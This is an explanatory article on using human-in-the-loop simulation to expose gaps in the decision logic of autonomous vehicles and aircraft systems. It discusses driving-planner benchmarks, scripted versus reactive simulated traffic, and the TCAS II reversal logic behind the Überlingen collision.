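# Human-in-the-loop simulation for finding gaps in the decision logic of autonomous systems

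## Decision logic and the kinds of simulation used to test it

Human-in-the-loop simulation is a test method in which at least one real person takes part in a simulated situation in real time and affects the outcome. Flight and driving simulators work this way, and aviation authorities use the method to try out new procedures with air traffic controllers who direct simulated aircraft. The method can also expose faults in the decision logic of autonomous systems (vehicles, aircraft, robots and software agents that select their own actions). People do things that no programmer wrote into a simulated driver or customer, and some of those actions lead the system into situations its designers did not plan for.

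The *system under test* is the autonomous system whose decisions the testers want to examine. Every other party in a test run, such as a driver, pedestrian, pilot or customer, is an *actor*, and a real person who plays an actor is a *participant*. The *decision logic* is the part of the system that selects an action. It is separate from the sensing, so a car's cameras can locate a cyclist correctly while the decision logic picks the wrong moment to overtake. A *gap* is a situation for which the logic has no suitable branch, or in which it ranks a bad option first.

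### How an autonomous system selects an action

The simplest form of decision logic is a decision tree, a chain of conditions that ends in an action. A *guard* is a condition that must be true before the logic takes a given branch. The textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) builds up logic of this kind for the arcade game Pac-Man. In the first version, Pac-Man only eats pills. The second adds a guard, "ghost close", so that he runs away when a ghost is near. This version has a gap because Pac-Man can eat ghosts for a while after eating a power pill, but he still flees from them when he should chase them. Adding another guard, "ghost scared", closes the gap by switching him to chasing the ghosts while he can eat them.

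A state machine adds a memory of what the system is doing. It consists of states, such as "follow lane" or "wait at junction", and transitions between them. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (2024) explains that each state contains a controller that produces some behaviour, and that an event, often a result of that behaviour, moves the system to the next state. A transition can also have a guard, a condition that must be true for the transition to happen. According to *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, most teams in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles, used state machines for their logic.

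State machines become hard to check as they grow. A machine that must react to anything at any moment needs a transition from nearly every state to nearly every other. Ten states can require 90 transitions, and an eleventh can add 20 more, each of which somebody has to think through. Designers can reduce the connections by grouping states into larger ones, but according to the textbook, a reactive machine still ends up with some densely connected parts.

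Behaviour trees, which came into robotics from computer games, deal with this differently. The program runs through the tree from the root many times a second and rechecks the conditions on each pass. In the textbook's example, a robot finds a ball, picks it up and carries it to a bin. If somebody knocks the ball to the floor on the way, the condition "ball close" fails on the next pass and the robot goes back to fetch it, without needing a special transition for dropped balls. Software of this type is now common. *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026) describes the BehaviorTree.CPP library as the de facto standard in robotics and notes its use in Nav2, a widely adopted navigation package.

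In principle, any execution of a behaviour tree has a counterpart in some state machine, and vice versa, so changing from one format to the other does not remove gaps in the decision logic. In the ball example, the other person might pick up the ball and walk off with it in plain view. The robot would then go after the person, because the ball's position is known, the ball is not close, and no condition tests whether somebody else is holding it.

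Guards determine the kind of action the system takes next. *Option evaluation* often determines the details, such as how fast and exactly where to go. The software generates candidate actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores them and selects the best. A simplified lane change shows how guards and option evaluation work together.

```
sensor readings
   |
   v
STATE: follow lane
   |
   |-- guard "slow vehicle ahead AND next lane free" is false --> stay in lane
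   |
   '-- guard is true --> STATE: change lane
                           1. generate candidate paths and speeds
                           2. predict where the other vehicles will go
                           3. score each candidate: safety, progress, comfort
                           4. select the best, or brake if even that one collides
                                |
                                v
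                         act, then read the sensors again
```

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) presents a real planner of this type, PDM-Closed. It runs in nuPlan, a public simulator that draws on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. PDM-Closed first predicts the next eight seconds by assuming that every other vehicle and pedestrian will keep its current speed and direction. It then generates 15 candidate trajectories by combining five target speeds (20 to 100 per cent of the speed limit) with three positions in the lane (the centre and a metre to either side). It simulates its own car along each candidate for four seconds, scores the results for rule compliance, progress and comfort, and picks the highest-scoring one. If that candidate would still end in a collision within two seconds, an emergency brake overrides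 it. A hybrid built around this planner won the 2023 nuPlan competition, and *AGENTS-LLM* (2025) still ranked PDM-Closed as the top method on the benchmark.

The planner in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021) estimates a collision probability for each candidate trajectory, discards those above a threshold, and chooses the remaining one that covers the most distance. If all of them exceed the threshold, it chooses the one least likely to collide.

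All of this depends on the forecast in step 2. PDM-Closed uses a single forecast for all 15 candidates, so in its calculations other drivers do the same thing whether or not its car pulls out in front of them. If a driver in the next lane is travelling at 10 metres per second, the forecast puts that car 40 metres further on after four seconds. But if the driver accelerates at 2 metres per second squared to close the gap, the car covers 56 metres and takes up 16 metres of the space that the planner treated as free. The planner repeats its cycle and will detect the higher speed, though perhaps only when its car is already halfway into the lane.

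*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) describes a newer class of controllers that use a model of human drivers to predict the response to each manoeuvre and include that prediction in the scoring. Such a controller can take advantage of people's tendency to give way. But if it predicts incorrectly when they will do so, a dangerous option can get the highest score even though every guard and every part of the scoring works as designed.

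### Live, virtual and constructive simulation

Much of the vocabulary for simulations with and without people comes from the US military. General Paul Gorman proposed a three-way division for army training in 1991, and a Defense Science Board task force on which he sat settled the terms a year later, as Loper and Sitterle (2023) recount in *Evolving LVC to Include Evaluation of Human-AI Teaming Dynamics*. The Department of Defense (1998) included the definitions in a glossary. In a *live* simulation, real people operate real systems, such as a pilot flying a real jet on a mock mission. In a *virtual* simulation, real people operate simulated systems, such as a pilot using a flight simulator. In a *constructive* simulation, both the people and the systems are simulated. Real people may provide inputs but have no part in determining the outcome.

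The same glossary calls this division "problematic" because there is "no clear division between these categories". Human participation and equipment realism both vary continuously. The scheme also has no category for simulated people operating real equipment, which matters here because a driverless car on a public road roughly fits that description. Loper and Sitterle report that this fourth category still has no agreed name, although some people call it "autonomy". Their own example of it shows how hard the categories are to separate. In the AlphaDogfight trial, software flew an F-16 against an air force pilot in a virtual-reality simulator, but the software's F-16 was also simulated. By the 1998 definitions, the software's side was constructive and the pilot's was virtual.

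The definitions have also changed. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines the categories mainly by what is real in the test setup and much less by who operates it. It defines virtual testing as the use of simulated environments and systems, "often" with a human in the loop, so a test can now count as virtual without one. *Agents, Environments, Scenarios* (Janssen, Boyle and colleagues, 2020) replaces the categories with three scales on which it places each study: from human to artificial agents, from simulated to real environments, and from constrained to unconstrained scenarios.

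The first of those scales matters most for finding gaps in decision logic. *Pure simulation* here means simulation in which software plays every actor, which corresponds to the military's constructive kind. A simulation is human-in-the-loop if at least one actor is a real person who responds in real time.

The phrase "human in the loop" has other meanings, and a reader who searches for it will mostly find those. In machine learning, it means someone who improves a learning system by labeling data or correcting the system's output. In debates about autonomous weapons, it means a person who must initiate or approve an attack. (A human "on the loop" can only call the attack off.) In both cases the person supervises or teaches the machine. A participant in a test run instead plays a role in the scenario, such as the driver in the next lane, while the testers watch how the system under test responds.

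The simulation therefore has to run the system's real decision logic. Scarì and colleagues found that studies of how drivers react to automated cars have mostly used cars with simple, pre-programmed behaviour. Such studies can reveal a good deal about drivers, but they can't expose faults in the real decision logic because they don't run it.

### Actors, from recordings to people

Several kinds of software actor lie between the fixed traffic of a pure simulation and a person taking part in one, and they differ in how much they respond to the system under test. The table orders them from least to most responsive and uses the same event for each, in which the system under test pulls into the lane just in front of the actor's car.

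| Actor | What determines its next move | What happens at the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Positions logged on a real journey | The car continues along the logged path, even into the system under test |
| Timed script | A timetable that the tester wrote | The car brakes only if the timetable has it brake at that second |
| Triggered script | A few conditions, each with a fixed manoeuvre | The car brakes by a preset amount, if the tester wrote a trigger for this case |
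| Rule-based reactive actor | A formula, recalculated at every step | The car slows as the gap shrinks, by the same rule every time |
| Learned reactive actor | A model trained on recorded traffic | The car responds roughly as drivers in the training data did |
| Participant | A person's judgement | The person may brake, swerve, speed up to shut the gap, or fail to notice |

The first three are *scripted actors*, whose behaviour is fixed in advance. A triggered script responds a little, but only to cues its writer thought of. The next two are *reactive actors*, software that continuously changes its behaviour in response to the system under test.

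The commonest rule for reactive traffic is the intelligent driver model, which sets a car's acceleration from its own speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead:

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ its target speed, *s* the distance to the vehicle in front, *s\** the safety margin, *a* the acceleration limit and *δ* an exponent that the tester chooses. On an empty road the last term is close to zero, and the car accelerates until it nears its target speed. As the distance shrinks towards the safety margin, the last term grows to *a*, which cancels the acceleration. The formula has no term for a vehicle alongside with its indicator on, so a car that follows this rule alone responds to a merging vehicle only once that vehicle is in front. Until then, it neither makes room for the vehicle nor races it.

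Simulated drivers that react to the system under test are not always more realistic than recorded ones. A recording of a real driver stays realistic as long as the system does what the original car did. Once the system does something else, the recorded driver is still responding to the original car's movements. Scarì and colleagues therefore argue that recordings rule out any meaningful assessment of how a controller interacts. Reactive models respond to what the system does, but the simple ones in common use, such as the intelligent driver model, are known to misrepresent human driving.

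The choice of what controls the other cars can substantially change a simulation's result. In nuPlan, the other cars can follow their recorded paths or be controlled by the rule-based intelligent driver model. Dauner and colleagues replayed the original human drive under both conditions. It scored 94 out of 100 among recorded traffic and 80 among rule-based traffic. The driving was identical, so the other cars caused the 14-point difference, presumably because they strayed from the positions that the human driver had been steering around. Rule-based planners also lost points when *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the simple reactive traffic with a more realistic kind.

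### Why testing starts without people

Despite these limits, nearly everyone starts with pure simulation, for good practical reasons. Geller, Becker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* that random driving on real roads would have to cover extremely long distances to give statistically significant results. Simulation costs less and runs automatically, and testers often follow it by repeating selected cases in the real world.

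A constructive simulation can also run faster than real time, while a simulation with a person in it has to run in real time because the person needs that time to decide. The test set that Dauner and colleagues used has 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each, or about four hours and forty minutes of driving. A participant would need at least that long to go through the set once without a break, and developers may want to rerun it after every change to the code.

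Deterministic runs are also repeatable. The same inputs give the same result, so a developer who changes one guard can rerun the scenario and attribute any difference to that change. Human participants may behave differently on each run, since a driver whom the car has cut off once will be ready for it the second time. Simulated runs are also safe because a collision between two simulated cars hurts nobody, though a driving simulator with a human participant shares that advantage.

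The Department of Defense therefore advises testers of autonomous systems to begin with mostly constructive elements and to add virtual and live ones as the system matures. It also warns that simulation tools can be expensive and that real environments and behaviour are hard to model accurately. Geller and colleagues write that developers typically model the vehicle under test in great detail but often use simplified models for other road users.

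## Why scripted actors leave parts of the logic untested

Scripted tests can miss a gap in the decision logic in four ways, which an invented example helps to distinguish. A parked lorry has narrowed a street to one lane. A driverless delivery vehicle and an oncoming car reach opposite ends of the narrow stretch at the same time, and both stop. The vehicle's logic has two states for this situation. In "wait", the vehicle stays put until the car is stationary or gone, then switches to "enter". In "enter", the vehicle drives into the narrow stretch, but if the car starts to move towards it, it backs out and returns to "wait".

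The testers write two scripts for the car. In "always drives", the car drives straight through, and the delivery vehicle waits for it, then goes. In "always waits", the car stays put and the delivery vehicle goes first. Neither vehicle crashes or gets stuck, so the logic passes both tests.

### Guards that depend on a response

A real driver may hesitate. Suppose the encounter unfolds in short turns. The driver either waits or moves in each turn, and either party needs two turns in a row to get through the gap. This driver reacts slowly, always responding to what the delivery vehicle was doing a moment ago.

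| Turn | Hesitant driver | Delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has just arrived, so waits | Starts into the gap |
| 2 | Has only seen the vehicle standing still, so moves | Backs out |
| 3 | Has now seen it start, so waits | Starts again |
| 4 | Has now seen it back out, so moves | Backs out again |

The fifth turn repeats the third. The logic does not count failed attempts, so the starting and stopping continue as long as the driver keeps responding this way.

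The fault is in the transition from "enter" back to "wait", which neither script triggered. In "always drives", the vehicle does not enter until the car has gone, and in "always waits", the car never moves. The guard on that transition can become true only if the other driver changes their mind after the vehicle has set off, and a fixed script does not allow for that.

Four turns with two possible responses each give 2⁴ = 16 sequences, of which the scripts cover two. Twelve of the remaining 14 are harmless because they contain two waits or two moves in a row, which lets somebody through. The other two strictly alternate and leave both parties stuck. A tester who added one of these 14 at random would have a one-in-seven chance of finding the fault.

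The same limitation affects real test catalogues. *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-Based Testing* (Queiroz, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) examines 18 situations that NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, lists as leading to crashes between vehicles, and judges 14 of them impractical to stage with predefined paths and speeds. In one, a parked car has to pull out just ahead of the vehicle under test. Unless that vehicle arrives exactly when planned, a car following a fixed schedule will pull out too early to matter or too late for anyone to avoid it.

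### Estimates for options that the system rejects

Suppose the developers now replace the two-state rule with option evaluation. The delivery vehicle compares the cost of going first with the cost of waiting:

$$\text{cost of going} = 2 + 60(1 - q) \qquad\qquad \text{cost of waiting} = 8$$

Here *q* is the chance that the other driver yields. The 2 is the penalty for the time it takes to drive through, the 60 for the trouble if both end up in the gap, and the 8 for the delay from waiting. The developers' model of drivers gives *q* = 0.97, so the expected penalty for going is 2 + 60 × 0.03 = 3.8, well below the 8 for waiting. But if only 80 in 100 real drivers yield, the penalty for going rises to 2 + 60 × 0.20 = 14, and waiting is the better choice. The two options are equal at *q* = 0.9. The model can therefore overstate people's willingness to yield by up to seven percentage points without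 changing which option is better, but beyond that the vehicle picks the wrong one every time.

Neither script can show whether the true figure is 3 per cent, as the developers expected, or 20 per cent. Going looks safe if the scripted driver always yields. If the driver never yields, there is a conflict in the gap, but the developers already expected that in some cases, and the script doesn't show how often it happens.

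A test run also shows the result of only the option the system selects. When the vehicle goes first, the run provides no evidence about whether 8 is the right figure for waiting. Perhaps most drivers would have come through quickly and the right figure was only 3. Waiting would then have been better even at *q* = 0.97.

A model that underestimates how often people yield is even harder to notice. If the model's *q* is 0.80 and the true figure is 0.97, the vehicle waits every time at a cost of 8, when going would have cost 3.8. Because the vehicle always waits, drivers never get to yield to it, so no run contradicts the estimate and the waiting looks like politeness. Putting real people in the simulation doesn't solve this by itself, because they too respond only to what the vehicle does. Testers have to make the vehicle go in some runs where it would have waited, or estimate *q* from another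 source.

### One model on both sides of the test

Developers need a model of human behaviour for the planner's forecasts, and testers need one to control the simulated traffic. Using the same model for both saves work. In the example, the simulated driver would then yield in about 97 of 100 runs, the average cost of going would be near 3.8, and the test would appear to confirm the planner's estimate. Ten thousand runs would make that average more precise but would still provide no information about real drivers.

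Interaction-aware controllers, which predict how people will respond to each manoeuvre, are especially exposed to this problem. In *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022) reviewed how researchers had tested such controllers. Many had used simulated drivers whose models nobody had checked against natural driving. Three of the studies they cite used one unvalidated model, the intelligent driver model, to predict other drivers, and three others used it to simulate them. Because these were different studies, the review doesn't show any controller passing a test against its own model.

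The three Delft researchers then replicated and checked the driver model in an influential controller by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues. The model assumes that drivers weigh up speed, position in the lane, staying on the road and distance from other cars. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the weights that would explain a person's driving. They extracted 5,581 lane changes to the left from drone recordings of German motorways and fitted a separate simulated driver to each. The fitting succeeded for 3,279 of them.

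Each simulated driver then faced the same situation it had learned from, with perfect information about where the surrounding cars would go. Every human in these recordings had changed lane safely. Of the simulated drivers, 40.2 per cent changed lane, 18.1 per cent stayed behind the car in front, 26.7 per cent collided and 15.0 per cent left the road. Those that changed lane left a shorter average time gap to the car ahead than the humans did, 0.85 seconds against 1.05.

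The collisions result from a crude assumption about distance. The model places a zone of fixed size around every other car and penalises a driver for entering it. Careful drivers do enter that zone when they change lanes in dense traffic, and the fitting procedure can only match this behaviour by setting the penalty low, as if they cared little about collisions. Because the zone in the next lane still carries some penalty, the simulated driver gains nothing by moving over, and drives into the car ahead because the penalty for that is low as well.

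A controller with such a model might accelerate because it wrongly expects a neighbouring car to stay in its lane, or hang back unnecessarily because it overestimates how aggressive people are. Siebinga and colleagues didn't run the controller itself, so they could not tell how often either mistake would happen. Their simulated drivers also looked only a fifth of a second ahead and learned from one manoeuvre each. The 40 per cent figure therefore applies only to this version of one model, and other driver models may do much better.

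The later Delft study by Scarì and colleagues did test a controller by Sadigh's group with human drivers. The controller's original evaluation had involved eight people. Twenty participants, in ten pairs, wore virtual-reality headsets and drove through a motorway merge, sometimes on the motorway and sometimes on the slip road. After ten practice runs, each person drove 40 trials, half against the other participant and half against the controller. The researchers told participants that they would drive only against each other, but gave the cars different colours so that participants could describe them afterwards.

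The collision rate was about 1 per cent between two people (3 collisions) and 3 per cent with the controller (11 collisions), a difference that was not statistically significant. But participants spent significantly more time looking at the automated car, and they reported feeling safe less often after merging with it. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently. One wrote that the green car, which the controller was driving, "didn't know what he wanted to do—accelerate or stop".

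Five participants said they took the initiative around the cars they distrusted, for example by speeding up to merge in front. Seven became more cautious and kept their distance or let the other car act first. The same automated driving therefore made some people less likely to yield and others more likely to. A planner that uses one value of *q* for all drivers would be wrong about both groups, and it would not account for how its own behaviour caused the difference.

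The study does not trace any of this to a fault in the controller's logic. It excluded all 14 collisions from further analysis because it aimed to understand typical merges. A tester looking for gaps would have started with the 11 collisions that involved the controller. The simulator also had no rear-view mirrors, and most of the participants were students or researchers at the university, which may have affected how they drove and what they noticed.

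### Scripts by people who think like the designers

A script contains only behaviour that somebody thought of. If the developers of the delivery vehicle never imagined a driver who keeps changing their mind, the logic has no branch for one. Colleagues who have read the same requirements and sat in the same meetings will probably not write a script for one either. The omission in the test then matches the omission in the logic, and every run passes. (Aircraft designers have made assumptions of this kind about how pilots would respond.)

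Queiroz and colleagues found a driver their model had not allowed for when they compared their simulated drivers with drone recordings of a busy junction in Waterloo, Canada. In each of 100 tests, a simulated driver replaced one real car, first with standard settings and then with settings tuned to that car's driving style. Tuning reduced the average distance between the simulated and the real car from 4.27 metres to 1.24. In the worst exception, tuning made the match 1.9 metres worse, because the real driver accelerated hard when the light turned green and then slowed down for no apparent reason. The researchers suggest that a dedicated manoeuvre could reproduce such behaviour. It probably could, but they saw the need for one only after a real driver had behaved this way.

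One remedy is to take scenarios from sources outside the design team. Moylan (2020), in *Never feed it after midnight*, describes how OmniCAV, a British project for testing driverless vehicles, combined accident databases, insurance claims and a formal hazard analysis. The hazard analysis alone produced more than 3,000 scenarios for the driving system and more than 5,000 for the brakes. Moylan works for a simulation company that took part, so he has a reason to think well of the approach, but he acknowledges that unidentified interactions make the simulation less effective. The accident and insurance records also come from traffic in which nearly all the drivers were human, so they contain little evidence of how people respond to a vehicle that edges into a gap and backs out again.

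Moylan also explains why a shared gap in decision-making does more harm in an automated fleet than among human drivers. A situation that confuses one person may not confuse the next, but vehicles with the same software will all make the same mistake.

### Collisions that a real driver would avoid

Scripted traffic can also cause a system to fail a test when it did nothing wrong. If the system under test brakes a little earlier than the car in the original recording did, a recorded car behind it follows its logged path and hits it. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, lists fewer false collisions as one benefit of reactive traffic.

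*SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021) compared a planner's errors in simulated traffic that reacts to other cars with its errors in replayed recordings. The team, from Lyft's self-driving division, trained the simulated traffic on 1,000 hours of recorded driving. To check that it reacted, they placed a stationary car in front of a moving one in 960 scenes. The moving car avoided a collision in 97 per cent of the scenes when the trained model controlled it, and in none when it replayed a recording. When the team then tested the same planner in both kinds of traffic, the number of errors differed significantly in two categories, rear collisions and passiveness (holding back).

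The team examined the rear collisions in replayed traffic and found that some were false alarms. Reactive traffic also exposed a real fault that is hard to observe in a replay. The planner had learned by imitating human drivers and wrongly treated the movement of other cars as its cue for what to do. In a replay, the surrounding cars set off on schedule whatever the planner does, which presumably supplies the cue. Reactive cars may wait for the planner while it waits for them, like the two parties at the narrow gap.

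Newer simulators show the same contrast. In *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), replayed traffic caused many collisions when the tested vehicle departed from the recording, and every learned model caused substantially fewer. But the models that imitated recorded driving most closely were not always the best at reacting. For example, the MTR model followed the recordings less accurately than the CTG model but had fewer collisions with the tested vehicle. A good realism score therefore doesn't guarantee that simulated drivers will respond sensibly to something new.

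Reactive traffic that follows simple rules can even be worse than a replay. *nuPlan-R* tested one planner on a set of difficult scenarios and found a collision rate of 1.53 per cent among recorded cars, 2.33 per cent among cars that followed the intelligent driver model, and 1.45 per cent among cars with learned behaviour. It attributes the higher rate to that model's late reactions to anything that isn't directly ahead. *Towards Interactive Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Liu, Zhao and Sun, 2024) criticises such traffic for being too cautious and rarely creating the dangerous situations a test needs. Both criticisms can be true, because a car can brake for whatever is in front of it and still ignore everything else.

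Background cars that react to the tested car can hide its errors. *LitSim* (2024) found that reactive background cars had fewer collisions of every kind, including those in which the tested car was at fault. If the tested car fails to yield at a stop sign and the other cars brake in time, a test that only counts collisions will record a pass. Replayed traffic would expose the error if a recorded car happened to be crossing at that moment.

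Average scores can hide most of these gaps in testing. *MDG* (2025) lists results for several planners on two standard sets of nuPlan scenarios, where the reactive traffic follows the intelligent driver model.

| Planner | Scenario set | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Val14 | 92.84 | 92.12 |
| PDM-Closed | Test14 | 90.05 | 91.63 |
| Intelligent driver model | Val14 | 75.60 | 77.33 |
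| Intelligent driver model | Test14 | 70.39 | 74.42 |

The score of PDM-Closed, the planner that assumes everyone else will keep a constant speed and direction, changes by less than two points, sometimes up and sometimes down. The choice of traffic may still matter, because the score combines progress, rule compliance and collisions over a whole set of scenarios. The planner can do better in some and worse in others with little change in its average. Separate counts for each type of error, like those in the Lyft experiment, are more informative.

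The planner that uses the intelligent driver model does better on both sets when the surrounding cars use it too. This is weak evidence that sharing a model inflates the planner's results, because the gains are small and PDM-Closed also improved on one of the sets.

### Whether more scripts would be enough

One objection is that the testers should have written better scripts. Once somebody has thought of the hesitant driver, a script for one takes minutes to write, and a computer could run all 16 sequences almost at once. Scripts also don't have to follow a fixed timetable. Queiroz and colleagues gave their simulated drivers behaviour trees and let them replan their paths as the tested vehicle moved. This let them stage all 18 of the NHTSA situations apart from one variant.

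They also found crashes this way without a human in the simulation. They tested driving software from the University of Waterloo that had already driven on public roads. A simulated driver repeatedly cut in front of the tested vehicle, aiming for a spot that the vehicle would still occupy unless it braked. With an initial gap of 2 metres, the software avoided a crash when the simulated driver aimed 2 metres too far back, but crashed when it aimed 5 metres too far back. With an initial gap of 5 metres, the software avoided a crash in both cases, and crashed only when the researchers made the cut-in even more aggressive. They call the pattern non-obvious, and a tester with one or two fixed cut-in scripts could easily have missed it.

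This argument is strong for guards. Ten turns instead of four give 1,024 possible sequences, and a third response, such as creeping forward, raises that to 59,049, but a computer can still run that many. Real drivers vary their speed and timing continuously, so even one scenario has, in Moylan's words, "an unlimited number of permutations". Automated search can still look for the promising ones. With enough effort, testers can probably exercise most of the branches that the developers wrote.

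Adding more scripts helps much less with testing option evaluation. If the testers run all 16 sequences at the narrow gap, they learn what the delivery vehicle does in each one, but not how often real drivers produce each sequence. Going first is right if 97 per cent of drivers yield and wrong if 80 per cent do, but the 16 runs would give the same results in both cases. The testers have to observe people to find out how often drivers yield.

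That doesn't have to mean putting them in a simulator. Siebinga and colleagues recommend first checking driver models against recordings of natural traffic, preferably made by drone so the drivers don't know anyone is watching. This is cheaper than an experiment with participants and puts nobody at risk. It works less well for a vehicle that behaves unlike anything in the recordings, and most participants in the merging study noticed that the controller behaved this way. For such a vehicle, testers have to watch people respond to the vehicle itself.

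Siebinga and colleagues caution that people may drive differently in a simulator than on the road, partly because they are in no danger. If 80 per cent of participants yield at the narrow gap, the figure on a real street might be 75 or 85 per cent, but the right decision would be the same. Going first would become the right choice again only if the simulator understated people's willingness to yield by more than ten percentage points.

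## Aircraft systems whose logic assumed a pilot response

In aviation, investigators can often compare the assumed human response with the real one, because designers document how they expect pilots to react, regulators review those assumptions, and flight recorders show what the pilots did.

### How TCAS II chooses between climbing and descending

TCAS II warns airline crews of an imminent mid-air collision and tells them how to avoid it. The United States has required it on airliners with more than 30 seats since the end of 1993. It works independently of air traffic control. Its computer tracks nearby aircraft by radio and divides their distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left until the closest approach. When that time falls below a threshold (15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude), the computer issues an instruction such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend", which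 the pilots have to carry out.

TCAS II chooses a direction by comparing two options, according to a booklet by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The computer projects the other aircraft's path and calculates how much vertical separation a climb or a descent by its own aircraft would give at the closest approach. It normally picks the direction that gives more separation, but it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation (300 to 700 feet, depending on altitude) without doing so. If both aircraft have TCAS II, their computers exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

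For these projections, the designers assumed that the pilot would start to manoeuvre within five seconds, accelerating at 0.25 g (a quarter of gravity) until the aircraft was climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. For any later instruction in the same encounter, they assumed a response within 2.5 seconds, an acceleration of 0.35 g and a climb or descent rate of 2,500 feet per minute.

In a simple example, two aircraft are level at the same altitude, between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, and are 25 seconds from their closest approach. The required separation at that height is 350 feet. One crew receives a "climb" instruction and the other aircraft stays level. At 0.25 g, the first aircraft takes about 3.1 seconds to reach a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second).

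$$\text{height gained} = \tfrac{1}{2}(25)(3.1) + 25\,(25 - 5 - 3.1) \approx 461 \text{ feet}$$

A pilot who takes ten seconds to respond gains about 336 feet, slightly less than the requirement but still enough to miss the other aircraft. The margin therefore covers a slow pilot fairly well, but not one who flies the other way.

### What pilots did in service

The developers ran millions of computer simulations, tried early versions with pilots in simulators, and put prototypes on airliners. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew about 900 hours with the TCAS displays hidden from the crew, which could show how often the system would issue an instruction but not how pilots would respond. In 1987 it flew another 1,200 hours with pilots able to see and follow the instructions. United and Northwest then flew about 4,500 hours on four aircraft. The participants concluded almost unanimously that the system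 was safe and effective. But with so few equipped aircraft, two of them can hardly ever have come into conflict with each other, so these trials presumably revealed little about how pilots respond when both crews receive instructions.

Wider use exposed several wrong expectations. Airline operations, and not simulation, brought the three in this table to light.

| What the designers expected | What pilots did | Change to the system |
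|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a collision usually takes less than 300 feet of height change | They often moved much further, which disrupted air traffic control | Version 7 issues fewer instructions and limits the height change |
| A pilot who is climbing will descend when told to, and vice versa | They did not follow most instructions of this kind | Version 7 first limits the climb or descent if the aircraft are still well separated |
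| "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" will make a pilot climb or descend more slowly | Some climbed or descended faster | Version 7.1 replaces it with "level off, level off" |

A more basic assumption was that pilots would follow the instructions at all. Up to version 6.04a, once two TCAS computers had agreed which aircraft would climb, neither could reverse its instruction. Chludzinski (2009), in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1*, writes that the designers had considered reversals unnecessary because they assumed both pilots would follow their instructions, an assumption that "turned out to be false". Her employer, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, had developed the coordination between the two computers.

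Version 7 therefore allowed a reversal. If one pilot ignored a "climb" instruction and descended, the system could tell the other pilot to stop descending and climb. In an early form, reversals reduced the separation between the aircraft more often than they increased it. A revised form did much better, and the developers accepted it in 1997, when time and money were running short. The same shortage limited the in-depth analysis to encounters in which both pilots followed their instructions, so it left out the situation that reversals were meant to handle.

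A European programme that began monitoring real flights in January 2000 found the resulting gap by April, when its first working paper described a weakness in the reversal logic. The weakness arose when two aircraft close in altitude were both climbing or both descending because one pilot was not following the instruction. Changing the other pilot's instruction would have separated them, but the logic could prevent this because it gave priority to the aircraft with the lower transponder address, whichever pilot was disobeying.

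Nobody was in a good position to fix this. The FAA had phased out its TCAS office, the United States had stopped monitoring TCAS encounters, and the American standards committee responsible for the logic disbanded in 2001.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet under Zurich air traffic control. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute from the recordings.

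| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of nearby traffic | TCAS warns of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller orders a quick descent | |
| 36 | The crew begins to descend as TCAS issues "climb" | TCAS issues "descend" |
| 34 | | The crew begins to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
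| 13 | | The crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Both TCAS computers strengthened their instructions as the aircraft converged, but neither reversed them. A reversal would have sent the Boeing up while the Tupolev continued down.

Three seconds after the TCAS "climb" instruction, the Tupolev's copilot pointed out that it contradicted the controller, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot had no official role on this flight. Everyone in the discussion had received TCAS training, so training alone had not settled what they would do when a controller contradicted TCAS. The controller also told them that the other aircraft was ahead to the right when it was on their left.

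Even the crew that obeyed did not respond as the designers had assumed. The Boeing's pilot began within about two seconds, faster than the assumed five, but pushed the nose down much more gently. The recorder shows a change of about 0.1 g, compared with 0.25 g in the model. After the first instruction, the aircraft took 14 seconds to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute, instead of about eight in the model. After "increase descent", it took ten seconds to reach the higher rate, instead of about four.

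The BFU attributes the accident mainly to people and organisations. The controller noticed the conflict too late, the Tupolev's crew followed his instruction instead of the one from TCAS, and Zurich had long tolerated a single controller on duty at night. The published rules on TCAS were also incomplete and partly contradictory. Better reversal logic might still have separated the aircraft. The FAA traces the later change in that logic to this accident and to a near-collision over Japan in 2001, in which a pilot also flew opposite to the TCAS instruction. European monitoring had already described the gap in the logic more than two years before the accident.

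Simulation with participants could have found the problem, but only if the testers had reproduced the conflict between TCAS and the controller. A pilot alone in a simulator would probably follow the TCAS instruction. The Tupolev's crew also heard a controller order the opposite. The controller could not know about the TCAS instruction because the automatic link that would have relayed it was not yet in use. A useful test would have needed a second participant as the controller, or at least a scripted order that conflicted with TCAS.

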